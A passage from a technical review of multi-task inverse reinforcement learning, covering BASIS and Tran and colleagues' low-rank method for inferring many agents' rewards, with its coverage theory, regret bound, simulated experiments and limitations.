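*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) learns the features from the agent's own experience instead of from other agents. Its method, BASIS, first trains the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards. All the tasks share one φ and one ψ, but each has its own weights.

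Given a demonstrator with an unknown goal, BASIS starts from the average of the practice weights and keeps φ fixed. It then adjusts the weights and ψ to predict the demonstrator's actions, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. The earlier practice requires no human demonstrations, but it requires a simulator and a reward function for every practice task.

In one test, the agent had practised picking red, orange and green fruit as three separate tasks. The demonstrator wanted 80% red and 20% orange. BASIS beat the other methods' final results with less than a third as many demonstrations, but even with 10,000 demonstrations its return was 15 points below the expert's 40. After ten practice tasks in highway driving, BASIS kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns Q-values directly.

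A version of BASIS with no practice matched or beat all three competing methods in fruit picking and highway driving, so the way BASIS represents and fits the reward accounts for much of its success there. That version did poorly in a harder roundabout task, where practice mattered more. Abdulhai and colleagues built their own baseline that pre-trained on IRL tasks because they considered existing meta-IRL methods generally limited to small discrete environments. PEMIRL already handled continuous states, so comparing BASIS with it directly would have been informative.

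The practice tasks also have to cover what the demonstrator cares about. If none of them rewards keeping a safe distance, nothing trains φ to represent distance, and BASIS does not change φ afterwards.

### A low-rank matrix of choices

When a city closes a train line, a planner may want to predict each commuter's new route after seeing only a few of their old ones. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to make such predictions by inferring preferences from the behaviour of many commuters. Their method uses recorded behaviour, labelled by agent, from one shared environment. It needs no reward features and no simulator of that environment, but it needs the dynamics of the new one.

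The method starts with choices. It arranges them in a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each pair of state and action. The entries are logits, which compare each action with a fixed reference action a₀:

Θᵢ(s,a) = log πᵢ(a|s) − log πᵢ(a₀|s)

The main assumption is that this matrix has low rank, so that every agent's logits are a weighted sum of the same k patterns:

Θᵢ(s,a) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φⱼ(s,a)

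For 128 agents, 100 states and 5 actions, the matrix has 64,000 entries. With four patterns, the learner needs only about 2,500 numbers: 512 for the weights and 2,000 for the patterns. It chooses these numbers to make the recorded actions likely, with a penalty on large values that discourages unnecessary patterns. Each agent can have a different reward, unlike in discrete clustering, where all members of a cluster share one.

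### Solving for the patterns instead of the agents

To turn choices into rewards, Tran and colleagues use Cao and colleagues' formula, in which V can be any function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

They choose V by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy μ, as Hao and colleagues do. If that average is zero, V must satisfy

V(s) = −Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σ μ(a|s) E[V(s′)]

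with both sums over actions. This is a set of linear equations, so V and the reward are linear in the log-policy. A non-zero average only adds a fixed offset, which makes the relationship affine.

Because the conversion is linear, the learner can convert each pattern φⱼ into a basis reward ρⱼ once, then give agent i the reward Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ρⱼ. Each conversion resembles evaluating a fixed policy, and the learner does it by repeated regression on recorded next states. With 128 agents and four patterns, the learner does four conversions, while the single-task method that Tran and colleagues extend, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), would need 128. Adding an agent requires four more weights but no further conversions.

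The saving applies only to inferring rewards. Predicting behaviour in the changed environment still requires planning for each agent, because the soft-optimal policy is not linear in the reward.

### A shortcut that the theorem does not cover

The patterns describe logits, but the reward formula requires log-probabilities. The two differ by a normalising term:

log πᵢ(a|s) = Θᵢ(s,a) − cᵢ(s), where cᵢ(s) = log Σ exp Θᵢ(s,a)

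This term is not linear in the agent's weights. The log-policies may therefore have a higher rank than the logits, and an exact conversion can again require one solution per agent. Tran and colleagues' theorem covers the exact conversion, but their main experiments leave out cᵢ and convert the logits directly.

The omission can change behaviour. Since the reference action has a logit of zero, cᵢ(s) equals −log πᵢ(a₀|s). Apart from shaping, the shortcut adds this amount to the reward in state s. If an agent takes the reference action 50% of the time at one junction and 5% of the time at another, the added rewards are 0.69 and 3.00. A planner would then favour the second junction because of the researcher's choice of reference action. The problem disappears only in special cases, such as when actions do not affect the next state.

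In practice, the shortcut seems to do little damage to the rewards. Tran and colleagues compared the two versions in twelve settings. The exact version recovered the rewards better in five, the shortcut did better in five, and two showed no clear difference. With five to eight agents, the exact version took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long, and the gap grows with the number of agents. These comparisons measured the accuracy of the rewards, not of plans made with them in a new environment.

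### Coverage pooled across agents

Sharing patterns lets the learner estimate choices in places an agent has not visited. Suppose Ann's logit for turning left is 2 at one junction and 1 at another. Ben's is 4 at the first junction, and he never visits the second. If there is only one pattern, Ben's logits are twice Ann's, so his logit at the second junction must be 2.

To prove when this works with noisy data, Tran and colleagues define a coverage coefficient:

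c₀ = min over Δ of Σ dᵢₛ ‖Δᵢₛ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here dᵢₛ is the share of the data that comes from agent i in state s, Δ is a possible error in the logit matrix, and Δᵢₛ is the part of that error for agent i in state s. If c₀ is zero, some possible error affects only choices that the data never include. Many visits to a state are not enough to prevent this. For example, if everyone who passes through a station cares only about cost, their choices there cannot show how a person who dislikes crowds would choose.

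The condition is stricter than Ben's arithmetic suggests, because some possible errors break the low-rank pattern. If an agent never visits states that hold a tenth or more of a pattern's squared weight, c₀ is zero. Ben's unvisited states hold a fifth, so the theorem does not cover him. Tran and colleagues give an example with an unobserved agent-state pair and c₀ of at least 1/76, but that agent is indifferent between the actions in every state. The guarantee therefore tolerates much less missing data than pooling suggests. Rare visits are allowed, but they can make c₀ very small.

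When c₀ is positive and there are enough data, the theorem limits every agent's regret, the value lost by planning with the inferred reward in the new environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

(C/c₀) √( kν log(2(N+SA)/δ) / n )

N, S and A are the numbers of agents, states and actions, and n is the total number of recorded decisions. The factor ν depends on the largest share of the data from any one agent or state. C depends on the new environment and on how strongly errors in the logits affect its rewards. Quadrupling the data halves the bound.

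Adding more agents does not necessarily tighten the bound. If coverage is perfectly even, c₀ is 1/(NS), which falls as the number of agents grows. With a fixed number of decisions per agent, this cancels the benefit of the extra data. The bound is also very loose, because one constant inside C is about 54,000 with five actions and logits no larger than 1. It assumes a finite set of states and known source dynamics, whereas the experiments used neural networks and estimated the effects of the dynamics from data.

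Tran and colleagues tested the coverage idea by deleting data. In selected states, they removed observations from the agents who contributed most to one direction of preference. In control states, they removed the same number of observations without targeting that direction, and in a third group of states they removed none. After refitting, the error in the targeted direction grew steadily with the amount deleted, and the extra error was concentrated there. Because the control states lost as much data, this is good evidence that the variety of agents visiting a state matters as well as their number.

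### Three simulated domains

The main experiments used three simulations, each with four hidden reward features:

- In FourRooms, an agent collects coloured objects and can see only nearby squares.
- In Highway, drivers differ in how they value speed, collisions, distance to the car ahead and lane changes.
- In RecSim, a user chooses among recommended items on four topics, and loses interest in a topic after five to eight clicks.

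The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards in "off-support" states, which an agent did not visit but other agents did. There were 128 agents with 500 decisions each. GenPQR is the single-task method that Tran and colleagues extend. The clustering method is their adaptation of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' EM, with four clusters and no reward features.

| Domain | Low rank | GenPQR, each agent alone | IQ-Learn, each agent alone | Clustering |
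|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| FourRooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| RecSim | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The low-rank method was clearly best in FourRooms and RecSim, and clustering matched it on the highway. With only 100 decisions per driver, the low-rank method still scored 0.84 on the highway, while both methods that fit each driver separately fell to about −0.1. Tran and colleagues also varied the number of clusters in smaller populations of five or eight agents. With 10,000 decisions per agent, the best number of clusters in each domain scored 0.77, 0.53 and 0.34, compared with 0.84, 0.72 and 0.72 for the low-rank method.

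The low-rank correlations hardly changed between 8 and 128 agents, despite sixteen times as much data. Extra agents helped more when the learner froze the patterns and used them for new agents. Learning the patterns from 128 agents instead of 8 raised the new agents' off-support correlation by about 0.15.

The larger benefit was speed. The low-rank method's running time grew as N to the power 0.21, so sixteen times as many agents took about 1.8 times as long, while the time for separate fits grew roughly in proportion to N. With 128 agents, the low-rank method was about 13 times as fast as GenPQR on the highway, 6 times in FourRooms and 4 times in RecSim. IQ-Learn was faster for small populations but was no longer faster at 128 agents.

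### Planning for a changed recommender

High correlation does not guarantee good plans, so Tran and colleagues also changed the recommender to show each user's favourite topic less often, then planned a new policy from each inferred reward. Policies planned from the low-rank rewards achieved the highest share of the best possible return across the changes. Copying the original behaviour worked well when the recommender was unchanged but got worse as the recommendations moved further from the original ones.

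The methods differed most when the new policy spent time in states the user had not visited before. For each additional tenth of its time spent there, the return fell by 17.1 percentage points with IQ-Learn and 17.6 with GenPQR. With low rank, the return showed no clear trend (an estimated gain of 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 8.3).

This is the most direct evidence that the inferred rewards transfer, but it comes from one simulator, RecSim. Tran and colleagues left out Highway and FourRooms because plausible changes to them did not send agents into clearly unfamiliar states, and approximate planning would have made errors in the reward harder to isolate. The low-rank method also had its largest lead over separate fits in the table on RecSim.

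### When low rank fails

A few patterns are unlikely to be enough if people want unrelated things. If 128 commuters are heading for 128 different stations, each destination may need its own pattern, and one person's choices are little help in predicting another's. The fitted patterns may also leave out a preference that only one agent has, as ELIRL's two components left out the third driver's interest in speed.

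Choices can need more patterns than the rewards behind them have components. Suppose people care only about a café and a park. One road leads straight to the café, and another leads to a square where people can choose either. Ignoring discounting, and comparing each road with an alternative worth nothing, the logit for the second road is log(exp(café) + exp(park)). It is 4.02 for someone who values the café at 4 and the park at 0, and the same for someone with the opposite tastes. A third person who values both at 2 has the average of the other two people's rewards, but a logit of 2.69. Describing all three people's logits for the two roads and the choice in the square therefore takes three patterns, although their rewards have only two components.

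Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the rewards themselves are low-rank. They consider one agent whose reward changes over time, and look for the fewest components that explain its policy under known dynamics. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes low-rank rewards, but for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner receives rewards. Tran and colleagues' assumption about choices is easier to check, because researchers can observe choices but not rewards.

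In tests with different numbers of patterns, having too few lowered accuracy gradually, and having extra ones did little harm. The main experiments used four patterns. Accuracy levelled off at four in RecSim but kept improving beyond four in FourRooms and Highway, so the choices in those two environments were more complex than their four reward features.

The reference average can also be wrong. With a uniform reference policy and an average of zero, no place can be rewarding regardless of what one does there. This rules out a commuter who likes a quiet platform. The method would still find a reward that explains the commuter's old routes, but that reward might predict the wrong route after a line closes. Tran and colleagues normalised the true rewards in the same way before computing the correlations, so the correlations do not test the assumption. They leave validation on real behaviour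 to future work. Researchers could infer rewards from a city's travel records before a line closure, then compare the predicted routes with those commuters took afterwards.
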